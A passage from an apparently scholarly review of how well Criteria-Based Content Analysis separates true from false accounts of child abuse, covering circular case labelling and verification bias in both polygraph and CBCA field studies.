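Each of these 28 people had also described a real event from school. Among those with only images, the real event scored 12.5 on CBCA and the false one 7.9. Among those with a full memory, the scores were 13.6 and 12.8, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. With only 21 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and a childhood prank is very different from abuse. Still, someone who sincerely remembers an event that never happened can give an account that trained judges score about as highly as a true one, and a detective would have no obvious reason to find it less convincing.

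Researchers can't easily measure how strongly a rich statement influences the outcome of a real case, because they would need to know the truth independently of that outcome. But the children's ages offer a hint. In a study of Italian court files by Roma and colleagues (2011), the children averaged 9.2 years old in confirmed cases and 7.8 in unconfirmed ones. In Utah, Craig and colleagues (1999) found that accounts by children aged 10 to 16 met more content criteria than accounts by younger children (g = 1.1), whether the case was confirmed or doubtful.

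The Italian age difference could arise because courts are more easily persuaded by children who express themselves well, or because younger children's accusations are more often mistaken. The ages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The study with no overlap

Esplin, Boychuk and Raskin presented one of the earliest field studies of CBCA in 1988, and Raskin and Esplin described it again in 1991. The study compared statements from 20 confirmed cases of child sexual abuse with statements from 20 doubtful ones. In the confirmed cases, the accused had confessed or there was physical evidence. The doubtful cases had neither, so the researchers relied on signs such as the accused's persistent denial and the dismissal of the case.

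The confirmed statements scored 24.8 on average and the doubtful ones 3.6. The lowest score in the confirmed group was 16 and the highest in the doubtful group was 10, so any cut-off between them would have sorted all 40 cases correctly.

Such a clean result is suspicious because denials and dismissals are weak evidence that an accusation is false. If each doubtful case had a 20 percent chance of being true, the probability that all 20 were false would be about 1 percent. If the method were perfectly accurate, a few children in the doubtful group should then have received high scores, but none did.

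It is also surprising that none of the accounts in the confirmed group scored low. The researchers may have found 40 unusually clear cases. But we would also expect this pattern if thin accounts seldom led to a confession and often led to a dismissal.

The American psychologists Gary Wells and Elizabeth Loftus (1991) objected that the children in the confirmed group were older than those in the other group, so part of the gap in scores could reflect a greater ability to tell a story. This objection would apply even if every label were correct.

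Boychuk tried to overcome some of the study's weaknesses in her doctoral thesis (1991), which covered 75 cases from Phoenix, Arizona. Two experienced raters who did not know the outcomes scored every statement before they discussed the cases with an expert. This mattered because people involved in the research could have learned of the outcomes from the media.

Twenty-five cases had a confession, strongly abnormal medical evidence and a criminal sanction. Another 25 had a confession and a sanction, and Boychuk combined these two groups for the comparison. In the 25 doubtful cases, the accused had not confessed and had passed a polygraph test, doctors had found no medical evidence, and both an expert and a court had judged abuse unlikely.

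The average difference for a single content criterion was still large (g = 0.86), so raters' knowledge of the outcome is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the expert and the court may have doubted some of these children because their statements lacked detail, and blind scoring cannot correct a label that depends on the statement.

### An audit of the field studies

Because these faults vary from study to study, a pooled result depends heavily on which studies it includes. A systematic review of research published up to December 2022 examined this problem. The reviewers searched for tests of CBCA in English and German, including unpublished theses, and found 36 field studies, counting field quasi-experiments.

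Two coders noted which truth indicators from a list each study had used, then graded the study as sound, acceptable with reservations or unfit for inclusion. Besides counting the indicators, they considered how the researchers had combined them and whether the study had other serious faults. The coders agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.86, and settled the remaining differences by discussion. The reviewers don't mention hiding the studies' results from the coders, so a surprising result could have influenced a grade.

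They judged 12 studies sound and 2 acceptable with reservations, and excluded the other 22, including the study by Raskin and Esplin. They also excluded Niveau's study, because some of its cases overlapped with those of another Geneva study and because of how it established the truth.

They excluded studies that had used the content criteria themselves to decide which accounts were true, and studies whose raters knew how the researchers had classified the cases. They excluded others for reasons unrelated to circularity. Some had used raters with no training in CBCA, scored police notes instead of a verbatim transcript, or analysed the accused's explanation of the charges instead of an account of the event. Others had obvious statistical errors or described only a single case.

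Seven of the 14 remaining studies are quasi-experiments. Another is Bender's study of perjury, which the reviewers accepted only with reservations because he may have known the outcomes. The other six are archival field studies of child sexual abuse.

The reviewers could exclude studies that let experts confirm their own judgements, but they could not remove a persuasive statement's influence on the original files. All six remaining studies used confessions or other statements by suspects to help classify cases, and three of them, including Boychuk's, also used court decisions.

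## Which cases are left out, and how can that make a poor test look accurate?

A field researcher who relies on confessions can only study cases in which somebody confessed. Even if every confession is true, these may be the cases the test got right, while the ones it got wrong are left out. Psychologists worked out this problem during a long dispute over the polygraph, where the link between test and confession is unusually direct.

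In the most common polygraph test, the control question test, the examiner asks about the crime ("Did you stab John?") and also about past misdeeds in vague terms, such as whether the person has ever hurt someone to get revenge. Sensors record breathing, blood pressure and the skin's electrical activity. A person fails by reacting more strongly to the questions about the crime and passes by reacting more strongly to the vague ones. Critics doubt the theory behind the test because innocent people also know which questions matter. Researchers could settle the dispute by counting the test's errors if they had a reliable way to find them.

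### How the errors disappear

Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, explains that police tend to use the polygraph when they have no strong evidence and will probably not solve the case unless someone confesses. When a suspect fails, the examiner confronts him with the result and interrogates him. Some guilty suspects then confess, which verifies the result. A guilty suspect who passes is not interrogated, so he has little reason to confess, and nobody learns that the test was wrong.

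Suppose the police toss a coin instead. Of 100 guilty suspects, 50 fail and 50 pass. The police interrogate only the 50 who failed, and 20 of them confess. A researcher who later searches the files for suspects with a verified confession finds those 20, who all failed. She reports a hit rate of 100 percent, although the coin missed half of the guilty suspects.

Errors on innocent suspects drop out of the sample in a similar way. Researchers count a suspect as innocent when somebody else confesses. Suppose police have two suspects, one of them guilty, and test them one at a time, stopping when one fails. If the innocent man fails, they never test or interrogate the guilty man, so he is unlikely to confess. If the innocent man passes, they test the guilty man, who may fail and confess. Innocent suspects therefore tend to be cleared only if they passed.

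In 1991 Iacono combined the two arguments in a thought experiment about 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect. The test works at chance. The guilty suspect goes first in half of the cases, police stop testing when someone fails, and 20 percent of the guilty suspects who fail confess. Nobody else does. These assumptions lead to 1,200 tests:

| Suspect | Result | Tests | Verified by a confession |
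|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Failed | 300 | 60 |
| Guilty | Passed | 300 | 0 |
| Innocent | Failed | 300 | 0 |
| Innocent | Passed | 300 | 20 |

The test is wrong 600 times, but a researcher who studies the 80 verified results will not find a single error.

Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, criticises a study in which Murray reported an accuracy of 99.4 percent for 552 criminal suspects. Of the 239 who failed, 104 confessed and 3 were cleared by another person's confession. Of the 313 who passed, 18 were cleared in the same way and none confessed, but the police had not pressed them to. Murray counted only 3 errors, the suspects who failed but were cleared, and so assumed that the test was right about the 427 people whose guilt or innocence nobody had established.

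Ruscio argues that a coin might have done as well as the polygraph. That is true of the headline figure, but 18 of the 21 suspects cleared by someone else's confession had passed, and a coin would be expected to pass only about 10 or 11. Either the polygraph was somewhat able to recognise innocent people, or police were less likely to find the real culprit after an innocent person failed. We can't tell which from Murray's figures.

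An examiner's own experience is no better a guide, because even an examiner with a poor test could give thousands of tests without ever being shown to be wrong. Ruscio cites one who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had never been shown to be wrong.

### How large the distortion can be

The thought experiment is extreme because it assumes that no guilty suspect who passes ever confesses. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) gives a milder example. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail the test and 100 pass. The confession rate is 30 percent among those who fail and 10 percent among those who pass, so the researcher finds 60 confessions among those who failed and 10 among those who passed. She calculates a hit rate of 86 percent, although the real one is 67 percent. If the real hit rate were 80 percent and the confession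 rates stayed the same, she would calculate 92 percent.

The distortion is easy to calculate with odds. The real odds that a guilty suspect fails are 200 to 100, or 2. Those who fail confess three times as often as those who pass, so the odds among confessors are:

2 × 3 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 correspond to 86 percent. The size of the bias depends on how much more often guilty suspects confess after failing the test than after passing it. If they confess equally often either way, there is no bias, and those who confess are a fair sample of the guilty, however rare confessions are. If guilty suspects who pass never confess, the hit rate among confessors is 100 percent, however poor the test is.

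A test can also look more accurate than it is if investigators accept almost any admission as confirmation. The National Research Council described a security screening programme at the US Department of Energy in which 85 of the first 2,000 employees showed significant reactions. All 85 then admitted minor security infractions, and some officials took this as proof that the test was highly accurate. But the committee had repeatedly heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed such an infraction, and nobody had put the same pressure on the employees who passed. If 95 percent of the 2,000 had something minor to admit, the test would have found 85 out of 1,900, or fewer than one in twenty.

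### Why blind rescoring does not solve the problem

Researchers usually have someone who knows nothing about the case score the charts again. This prevents the second scorer's expectations from affecting the verdict, but the sample still leaves out the guilty suspects who passed and the innocent ones who failed.

Blind rescoring also changes few verdicts. According to Iacono, when researchers rescored 267 police charts blind, the reliability between their scores and the original examiners' was 0.93. Scorers can agree on a person's reactions even if those reactions have nothing to do with guilt. Suppose that the test works at chance but the second scorer reaches the original verdict on 95 percent of the charts. Of the 20 guilty suspects in the coin example who confessed, he will say that 19 failed. The study's blind-scored hit rate is then 95 percent, but the test's real hit rate is still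 50 percent.

The examiner's expectations may also have affected the chart itself, through how he worded or asked the questions. Ruscio recalls that in 1986 the television programme *60 Minutes* hired three polygraph firms to investigate a camera theft that had not happened. The programme told each examiner that a different one of the four employees might have done it, and each examiner concluded that the employee named to them was lying. If each had chosen an employee at random, the chance of all three matching the hints would have been 1 in 64. A blind scorer given those charts might have reached the same conclusions if the examiners had made the accused employees more nervous.

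### Looking for evidence that did not depend on the test

Patrick and Iacono (1991) tried to avoid the bias by searching police files in Vancouver for evidence of guilt or innocence that did not come from an interrogation after the test. Of 402 polygraph cases, they considered the truth established in 89, with 52 guilty suspects and 37 innocent ones. Blind scorers then classified the charts.

| Suspects | Number | Hit rate | Verified independently of the test |
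|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 52 | 98% | 2% |
| Innocent | 37 | 55% | 65% |

Only one guilty suspect, the 2 percent, was verified independently, so the 98 percent hit rate is less impressive than it looks. Almost all the others had confessed after failing the test, and according to the confession argument, these are the guilty suspects a researcher would find. Iacono later wrote that the study could not be used to estimate the test's accuracy on guilty suspects, because police generally stopped investigating once someone had failed, even without a confession.

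A hit rate of 98 percent corresponds to odds of about 50 to 1. If the polygraph were no better than a coin flip, guilty suspects who failed would have had to confess about 50 times as often as those who passed. That is possible if police never interrogate anyone who passes. If those who failed confessed ten times as often, the real odds would be about 5 to 1, or a hit rate of 84 percent. The 98 percent figure is therefore compatible with a wide range of real accuracies, though the confession argument does not show that the polygraph works at chance.

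The result for innocent suspects is more informative, because police had often found the real culprit by other means, and some of the people who confessed had never taken the test. The hit rate was barely above chance (Iacono later gave it as 57 percent). The real rate may be even lower, since police mostly kept investigating cases in which the polygraph had not strongly implicated anyone. But with only 37 people, the data would fit a real hit rate between about 40 and 70 percent.

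Charles Honts, a psychologist who defends the polygraph, objected that Patrick and Iacono had misclassified some cases. One man failed when the examiner asked whether he had stolen a diamond ring. His brother had stolen it, and the man had sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted the result as an error about an innocent man, but Honts argued that the man had been trying to deceive the examiner about the theft. Both positions are defensible, so a researcher has to decide before seeing the results whether the test is supposed to detect guilt of the act the examiner asked about or any attempt to hide involvement.

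Honts (1996) partly repeated the study with a separate, smaller data set and found much better accuracy for innocent suspects. He also rated how strong the evidence of guilt or innocence was in each case, and found no relation between its strength and the polygraph scores. He argued that if confessions had biased the sample, the scores should have been related to how researchers confirmed the case.

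### The army study

Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, tested this idea on a larger set of cases. They reasoned that if confessions select the easy cases, the charts of guilty suspects who confess should look more deceptive than those of guilty suspects caught in some other way. Two of them worked at the Defense Department's polygraph institute, and the third had led the FBI's polygraph unit.

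The study began with 3,349 polygraph examinations by the US Army's criminal investigators between 1995 and 1997. It counted a case as verified if there was a confession that nobody had withdrawn, forensic evidence such as a urine test or surveillance tape, or proof that no crime had happened. Eyewitness testimony and court verdicts did not count. Among examinations that used one question format, the study compared 177 guilty suspects who had confessed with 61 who had not but whose guilt other evidence established. A computer program scored the charts, so the examiners' expectations could not affect the scoring.

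The average scores of the guilty groups did not differ significantly (F = 0.58). The hit rates below follow from the test statistics that Krapohl and colleagues published:

| Group | Number | Hit rate, inconclusive results counted as errors | Hit rate, inconclusive results left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession only | 149 | 72% | 84% |
| Confession and other evidence | 28 | 96% | 96% |
| Other evidence only | 61 | 77% | 89% |
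| Innocent | 16 | 69% | 100% |

If inconclusive results count as errors, the hit rate is 76 percent for the two groups of confessors together and 77 percent for suspects with other evidence only. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 points higher for the confessors to 13 points lower. In the National Research Council's example, 86 percent of the guilty suspects who confessed had failed, compared with 61 percent of those who did not confess. A difference that large is unlikely between the groups compared in the army study, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one.

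Those groups may not be the right ones to compare, however, because neither includes the important cases, the guilty suspects who passed and were never caught. If investigators lose interest in a suspect once he passes, they will be less likely to obtain a confession from him or find other evidence against him. Both groups will then consist mainly of people who failed, and their scores will look alike even if the test misses half of the guilty.

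Krapohl and colleagues had a partial answer. They said army investigators ran the polygraph at the same time as the rest of the inquiry, so the discovery of other evidence depended less on the test. But they did not report how the original examiners had judged the 61 suspects who had not confessed. Many passes among them would have shown that the army caught people the polygraph had missed.

The computer scoring may also have hidden some of the bias, because the original examiner's verdict decides who faces interrogation, and in an earlier study the program agreed with human scorers on only about 69 percent of decisions. Investigators had also interrogated the army suspects days before the test, and those who confessed then usually did not take it. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to agencies with similar practices. The study included only 16 innocent suspects, too few to confirm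 or refute Patrick and Iacono's main finding that the test is unreliable for innocent people.

Earlier comparisons that found little or no bias are weaker evidence than they seem. Raskin and colleagues (1988) found in Secret Service cases that guilty suspects who had confessed scored about 20 percent further in the deceptive direction than suspects whom examiners had judged deceptive without confirmation. Krapohl and colleagues consider the difference trivial because the unconfirmed suspects were still well past the threshold for failing. But those suspects were included because examiners had judged them deceptive, so their scores unsurprisingly indicated deception. The comparison again left out guilty suspects who had passed.

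### The National Research Council's judgement and the reply

The National Research Council found 194 separate studies of the polygraph, but only 57 both met minimal scientific standards and contained usable data on accuracy. It found no field experiments, and no field studies of criminal cases in which researchers had planned the data collection in advance. The best field studies used official records after the fact, and most did not report whether a failed test had led to a confession or changed the direction of the investigation. The committee concluded that field studies have a potentially serious bias towards overestimating accuracy. It also thought that the polygraph does better than chance, though far from perfectly.

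To collect better data, the committee suggested that examiners record exactly when a suspect made an admission and whether they had already told him that he had failed. It also suggested that agencies file some results away without acting on them and use the same method to establish the truth about everyone. David Lykken, a psychologist and critic of the polygraph, had proposed that the FBI do this. Krapohl and colleagues replied that the FBI would hardly ignore one of its tools when it had serious crimes to solve. That is understandable, but acting on the results leaves the main source of bias in place.

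Honts and Steven Thurber later criticized Iacono's thought experiment in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). They pointed out that police often test the remaining suspects after one has failed, that guilty suspects who pass sometimes confess later, and that the 20 percent confession rate was arbitrary. They are right that Iacono's assumptions do not describe ordinary police work, but his argument requires only that guilty suspects confess more often after failing than after passing, as the council's example shows.

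Honts and Thurber also cite Bonpasse's review of 215 wrongful convictions in which someone took a polygraph test. The innocent defendant had failed a test before trial in 23 cases and passed in 44. They argue that the numbers would be about equal if the polygraph were no better than chance. The difference is evidence that it does better, especially since failing a test might make a wrongful conviction more likely, which would add failures to the sample. But these records are also biased. As Iacono explains, when a defence lawyer arranges a test, attorney-client privilege protects the result, and the lawyer normally releases it only if the client passes. Some innocent people who failed may therefore be missing from the count. Even without them, about a third of the innocent defendants counted had failed.

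The most thorough defence of the test is *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, by Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021). They measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's actual guilt and the test's verdict, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It averaged 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. They think the field figure is higher partly because people react more strongly when they have more to lose. Biased case selection would also raise it. The comparison can't show how much each contributed, because the field studies all involved real consequences and nearly all relied on confessions.

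Honts and colleagues admit that the field studies are "disturbingly invariant" in method and that further research should take a different approach. They cite two exceptions, by Ginton and by Mao and colleagues, which tested people in pairs and estimated accuracy mathematically from the results, without needing confessions. The correlations were 0.80 and 0.72, about as high as in other field studies. This is the best evidence that the bias is modest, but it depends on assumptions that critics dispute. An examiner who knows that the first person in a pair failed may also read the second person's chart differently.

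In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar maintained that the test's error rate was still unknown. The polygraph probably does better than chance, but the field studies don't establish by how much.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this fault "verification bias". It arises when a test's result affects whether anyone finds out if it was right. Suppose that a screening test detects 60 of 100 patients who have a disease. Doctors take a tissue sample, which settles the diagnosis, from every patient who tests positive but from only 10 percent of those who test negative. They will confirm the disease in the 60 patients the test detected and in 4 of the 40 it missed. A researcher who uses only the confirmed cases will calculate a hit rate of 94 percent instead of 60.

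The test will look less accurate on healthy patients than it really is. Doctors will discover all 90 false alarms but confirm only 81 of the 810 correct negative results, so its apparent accuracy falls from 90 percent to 47. This doesn't happen with the polygraph, because an interrogation seldom proves that an innocent suspect is innocent, whereas a tissue sample can show that a positive result was wrong. Confession studies can therefore make a test look better on both guilty and innocent suspects.

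Medical researchers can correct the error if they choose at random which of the negative patients to examine. The 4 confirmed cases then represent about 40, so the correct hit rate is 60 out of 100. Polygraph researchers can't pick suspects at random from those who passed and find out which were guilty.

### What carries over to statement analysis

Researchers who test CBCA on police files face a similar problem. Thin accounts tend to lead to short investigations, so police may never confirm a thin account that is true. Researchers who accept only verified cases will leave that account out, as they do many others.

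The earlier examples of circularity depended on wrong labels, but missing cases can make a method look more accurate than it is even when every label is correct. Suppose there are 100 true accounts and 100 false ones, half of each are rich in detail, and a rule treats rich accounts as true. The rule is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Now suppose the police confirm 60 percent of the rich true accounts and 20 percent of the thin ones. Suppose also that false accounts come to light in 10 percent of the rich cases and 30 percent of the thin ones, because people doubt a thin account sooner. A study that included only these 60 resolved cases would find the rule 75 percent accurate.

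| Accounts | Rich, verified | Thin, verified | Apparent hit rate | Real hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30 | 10 | 75% | 50% |
| False | 5 | 15 | 75% | 50% |

The balanced accuracy appears to be 0.75 instead of 0.5, even though the researcher has labelled every case correctly. The assumption about false accounts is the less certain one. Investigators may check a detailed false account more closely, and a child who says more gives them more to disprove. If that happened often enough, the study would underestimate the method's accuracy on false accounts.

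Verification probably depends less on the test result in CBCA studies than in polygraph studies. A polygraph examiner can interrogate a suspect minutes after reading his chart, and may get a confession from the same person he tested. In a field study of CBCA, raters often score the transcript long after the police have closed the case. Their scores can't have affected the investigation, in which the police responded only to how convincing the child seemed. CBCA scores correlate imperfectly with that impression, so the ratio that drives the bias is likely to be smaller. Verification depends more on the test where the court has heard an SVA expert, as in Germany.

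The direction of the bias also differs from the polygraph's. Police pursue a suspect who fails a polygraph, so the test's successes at detecting lies come to light. In abuse cases, they pursue the accused when the child is convincing, so mainly true accounts that sound true come to light. This is most likely to exaggerate how well CBCA recognises true accounts, because children who described real abuse unconvincingly are left out.

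Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, but Krapohl and colleagues suggest checking whether the selected cases have more extreme scores than the population they came from. CBCA researchers could do something similar by scoring the statements they would otherwise discard because the truth is unknown, and publishing those scores beside the others. If the discarded statements scored much lower than the confirmed ones, some of the difference might be due to false accounts among them, but it would also be a warning that the study had left out true accounts that the method would have missed.

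## How have field studies tried to settle the truth without using the statement?

Seven archival field studies remained after the audit of CBCA research described earlier. Six concern allegations of child sexual abuse in the United States, Israel, England, Italy and Switzerland, and the seventh concerns perjury in Germany. In each, the researchers set a labelling rule, which specifies the truth indicators a file must contain for them to count an account as true or doubtful. They tried to choose indicators that do not depend on how well the witness tells her story.

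In every study, the accounts labelled true scored higher on average than the others. But the largest gap in average scores was more than four times the smallest, which may be partly due to the labelling rules.

### Labels from confessions, polygraph tests and court decisions

Boychuk's 25 clearest cases had medical evidence as well as a confession and a criminal sanction. She merged them with 25 cases that lacked the medical evidence, and reported only how the combined 50 compared with her 25 doubtful cases.

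The merger hides a useful comparison. The confession and the sanction can both depend on the child's account, but medical evidence does not. Police could confront the accused with any injuries doctors had found, even when the child had said little, but without such evidence they had to rely more on her account. Richer accounts in the middle group than in the clearest group would therefore suggest that good accounts had helped to produce the confessions, while poorer ones might mean that some of the confessions were false.

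The "doubtful" label has the weakness noted earlier, because it rests mainly on the opinions of an expert and a court, and both probably knew what the child had said.

The thesis also contains a typing error in the test statistic for details specific to the offence, one of the 19 content criteria. The printed statistic implies an effect size of 1.94, but the percentages in the thesis give only 0.41. Amado, Arce and Fariña's meta-analysis of children's statements later reported an average of 1.25 for this criterion from only five field studies, so the error may have inflated their figure. With the correction, Boychuk's average effect for a single criterion is the 0.86 given earlier (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 1.36).

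Craig and colleagues (1999) relied even more on what suspects did. They asked law-enforcement agencies in Salt Lake City for closed cases that were either confirmed or doubtful, and obtained 48. Of the 35 confirmed cases, 34 had a confession made before plea bargaining, and in the other, the accused had failed a polygraph test. In the 13 doubtful cases, seven children had retracted and nine of the accused had passed a polygraph test, so at least three cases had both.

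Doctors had found medical evidence in seven of the 13 doubtful cases. That share is surprisingly high, since Malloy and colleagues found such evidence in only about a fifth of the abuse cases that social workers had substantiated. In four of the seven, other facts made the allegation doubtful. For example, one child had had consensual sex with someone of the same age other than the suspect. Even so, the group was defined by retractions and polygraph results, and with this much medical evidence it may well include some children who told the truth.

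Four raters with about eight hours of training scored the interviews, and a content criterion usually counted as present if at least three of them had marked it. The summed score was higher in confirmed cases (g = 0.59), but the confidence interval (−0.05 to 1.23) includes zero. Craig and colleagues did report a statistically significant result from an analysis that also accounted for the child's age and the interviewer's training.

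The weak result may be partly due to the interviews. CBCA needs a narrative, and these transcripts contained little of one. The interviewers asked many direct questions, often several at once, which tends to produce short answers. Of the children's 6,963 utterances, 6,363 met no content criterion.

### Raters who judged the evidence without the account

In *Criterion-based content analysis*, Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues (1997) had one team read everything in the file except the child's account and judge how likely it was that the abuse had happened. Another team scored the accounts. The children were 28 boys and 70 girls in Israel, aged 4 to 13, and trained social workers had interviewed them in Hebrew.

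The first team used the Independent Case Fact Scales, which the researchers had written after consulting more than 20 prosecutors, defence lawyers, doctors, psychologists and other practitioners. The scales cover five kinds of evidence: medical findings, physical or material evidence, witness statements, the suspect's statements, and miscellaneous information. For each kind, at least two raters decided whether it made the allegation very likely, quite likely, questionable, quite unlikely or very unlikely, or allowed no judgement.

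The scales did not let raters use medical findings to call an allegation unlikely, because a normal examination does not show that nothing happened. After considering all five kinds of evidence, they rated the case as a whole. They disagreed about only two cases and chose the more cautious rating for both.

This is a better way to label doubtful cases than either American study used, because raters called an allegation unlikely only if there was evidence against it, not if it merely lacked support. The study excluded another 14 cases because their files did not allow a judgement. The second team scored the remaining 98 accounts for the first 14 content criteria, recording only whether each criterion was present.

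| Rating of the case | Cases | Average number of content criteria present |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 53 | 7.13 |
| Quite likely | 23 | 5.83 |
| Questionable | 9 | 5.33 |
| Quite unlikely | 10 | 4.70 |
| Very unlikely | 3 | 5.33 |

The 76 plausible accounts averaged 6.74 content criteria and the 13 implausible ones averaged 4.85, an effect size of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.23 to 1.42). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify about a third of each group. Lamb and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found larger differences, and they advised caution about using CBCA in court.

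Most of the evidence came from five content criteria that plausible accounts met more often: unstructured narrative, many details, links to a time and place, descriptions of interactions, and reproduced conversation. All of the accounts had a logical structure, so that feature could not distinguish the plausible ones. Details that a child reports accurately but misunderstands, which should be especially hard to invent, were too rare for the researchers to test. A rare feature can still be strong evidence in an account that contains it, but a study of this size cannot show that.

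Older children met more content criteria (a correlation of 0.40), but age was unrelated to plausibility, so it cannot explain the gap between the groups. The study's evidence was often limited, though. The raters had only one of the five kinds of evidence for 44 of the 98 cases, and two for another 41. Two of the kinds, the suspect's statements and those of witnesses, can depend on what the child has said, even though the raters never saw her account. The comparison also includes only 13 implausible accounts.

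### Several indicators at once

The strictest rule came from central England. In a study published in 2011, Akehurst, Manton and Quandte, in *Careful calculation or a leap of faith?*, began with 176 police files and kept 31. They looked for five indicators that an account was true. Three were strong:

- medical evidence such as DNA
- a video of the event
- corroboration by another victim or by a witness whom the child did not know

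The other two were a guilty verdict and a confession made before plea bargaining. A file needed at least three of the five, including at least one strong one.

For a fabricated account, the strong indicators were evidence that the offence was impossible as the child described it, and evidence that it could not have happened when she said it had, such as security footage of the accused elsewhere. The weaker ones were a full and plausible retraction and the accused's persistent plea of not guilty. A file needed three of these four, so at least one had to be strong. The researchers also dropped any file with an indicator that supported the opposite conclusion. This left 21 accounts that they considered true and 10 that they considered fabricated.

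Two professional psychologists scored the transcripts for 18 content criteria. They knew each child's age, but not which accounts were true or how many were. The summed score separated the groups about as well as in Israel (g = 0.85, confidence interval 0.08 to 1.61). A cut-off on that score classified 21 of the 31 accounts correctly, but the researchers had fitted it to those same accounts, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

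The psychologists did better when they gave their own verdict after scoring. One was right about 26 of the 31 accounts and the other about 25. Both recognised most of the true accounts, but the first accepted four of the ten fabricated ones as true, while the second accepted two. They disagreed about seven accounts.

The experts may have done better than the cut-off because they were skilled at weighing the features, something a simple sum doesn't do. But one of the strong indicators of fabrication may also be visible in the transcript. If a child describes something that contradicts the laws of nature, both the researcher who reads the file and the psychologist who reads the statement can notice it, and experts using the Validity Checklist are supposed to look for it. The label and the verdict would then depend on the same sentence, so their agreement would provide little evidence about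 the content criteria. Akehurst and colleagues treated the indicator as independent of the statement's quality, which is true in the sense that an impossible story can still be detailed.

The children who gave fabricated accounts were on average two years older than the others (12.6 versus 10.5). Older children's accounts generally meet more content criteria, so the age gap would tend to hide a difference in scores between the groups, although age and score were unrelated in this small sample.

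Welle (2016), in *A call to improve the validity of criterion-based content analysis (CBCA)*, reports a study with Niveau and other co-authors that applied a looser rule to files from the Geneva police. Of 225 statements by children, 93 concerned sexual abuse, and technical and legal obstacles reduced these to 60. The researchers labelled them using medical, scientific and physical evidence, witness statements, retractions, signs that someone had coached the child, and confessions that matched the child's account. They called 40 accounts confirmed and 20 unconfirmed.

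Three raters experienced in abuse cases scored all 19 content criteria from 0 to 2. They hardly agreed on the scores for unusual details and details specific to the offence, but their total scores agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). Welle and her co-authors used the area under the curve to measure how well the totals separated confirmed from unconfirmed accounts. This is the probability that a randomly chosen confirmed account scores higher than a randomly chosen unconfirmed one, and 0.5 is chance. The three raters' values were 0.68, 0.63 and 0.67. The effect size across raters was 0.67.

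| Rater | Confirmed accounts judged credible | Unconfirmed accounts judged not credible | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 85% | 40% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 80% | 55% | 0.68 |

The raters accepted about half of the unconfirmed accounts. Either they were too ready to believe a child or some of those children had been abused, and the study cannot show which. The confirmed children were also older, by 1.7 years on average. That difference could be due to chance, but all three raters were more likely to believe older children. The paper calls its results "less convincing" than some might wish and recommends adding new content criteria to classify more accounts correctly.

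### Requiring the experts and the court to agree

The Italian study is the largest of the six and has the most striking result. In *Validity of Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) at Trial in Free-Narrative Interviews* (2011), Roma, San Martini and colleagues started with 487 cases and removed unsuitable ones in stages. They first required that the child was aged 3 to 15, had adequate language and an IQ above 70, had no neurological or psychiatric disorder, and had given no more than two earlier interviews about the event. The allegation had to involve physical contact with someone the child knew, and the statement had to contain at least 1,000 words, not counting articles, prepositions and conjunctions.

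Next the researchers kept convictions only if the file contained at least one piece of independent evidence, such as a tapped telephone call, DNA, pornographic material showing the child, an independent witness or a confession that the accused had not withdrawn. Then they removed cases in which interviewers had asked suggestive questions. Two psychologists and a neuropsychologist, who had no access to the testimony or the verdict, classified each remaining case as likely or unlikely. The researchers removed any case where this conclusion differed from the court's. Finally, they dropped testimony that a judge had taken without the help of a child expert.

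| Stage | Convictions left | Acquittals left |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable child, allegation and statement | 158 | 81 |
| Independent evidence in convictions | 92 | 81 |
| No suggestive questions | 81 | 66 |
| Experts agree with the court | 74 | 59 |
| A child expert helped to take the testimony | 60 | 49 |

The 60 confirmed accounts scored far higher than the 49 unconfirmed ones (g = 2.66, confidence interval 2.15 to 3.18). If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify fewer than one account in ten.

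The selection is careful, but the two groups had to meet different criteria. None of the 81 acquittals had independent evidence that the abuse had happened, so the second stage could not remove any of them. When the experts later called 59 of the remaining 66 unlikely, they may often have meant only that the file contained no such evidence. If so, these cases are in the unconfirmed group because of the acquittal, and a court without other evidence decides mainly on the strength of the child's account.

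The same influence appears in the 66 convictions removed in the second stage, which the court reached without any of the listed independent evidence. These cases resemble the 81 acquittals in every respect that the researchers checked at that point, except that the court had accepted the child's account. Roma and colleagues were right to distrust these convictions, since including them would have made the circularity worse. But they kept the acquittals from the same kind of case, so a case without other evidence could enter the study only if the child had failed to persuade the court.

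The age gap between the groups probably explains only a small part of the result. The gap is 0.40 standard deviations, so if age correlated with scores at 0.40, as it did in Israel, it would produce a difference in scores of about 0.16 standard deviations. An explanation more favourable to CBCA is the quality of the material. These children had told their stories freely and at length, with a child expert present, which provided much more to assess than the direct questions used in Utah.

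### Cases about lying witnesses

Bender chose perjury cases to avoid a problem in all the abuse studies, where the accuser's credibility decides the case and is then what the study tests. His liars also had real reasons to lie. In more than half of the cases, the defendant had persuaded the witness to lie, and the witness risked prosecution by doing so. No laboratory study or quasi-experiment comes close to reproducing these conditions.

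He scored features that older German authors had proposed, since Steller and Köhnken had not yet published their list. The features that resemble CBCA's content criteria all scored higher in the true statements, with effect sizes from 0.23 to 1.65. Those he expected to find in lies were more common in the perjured statements, with effect sizes from −0.41 to −1.52.

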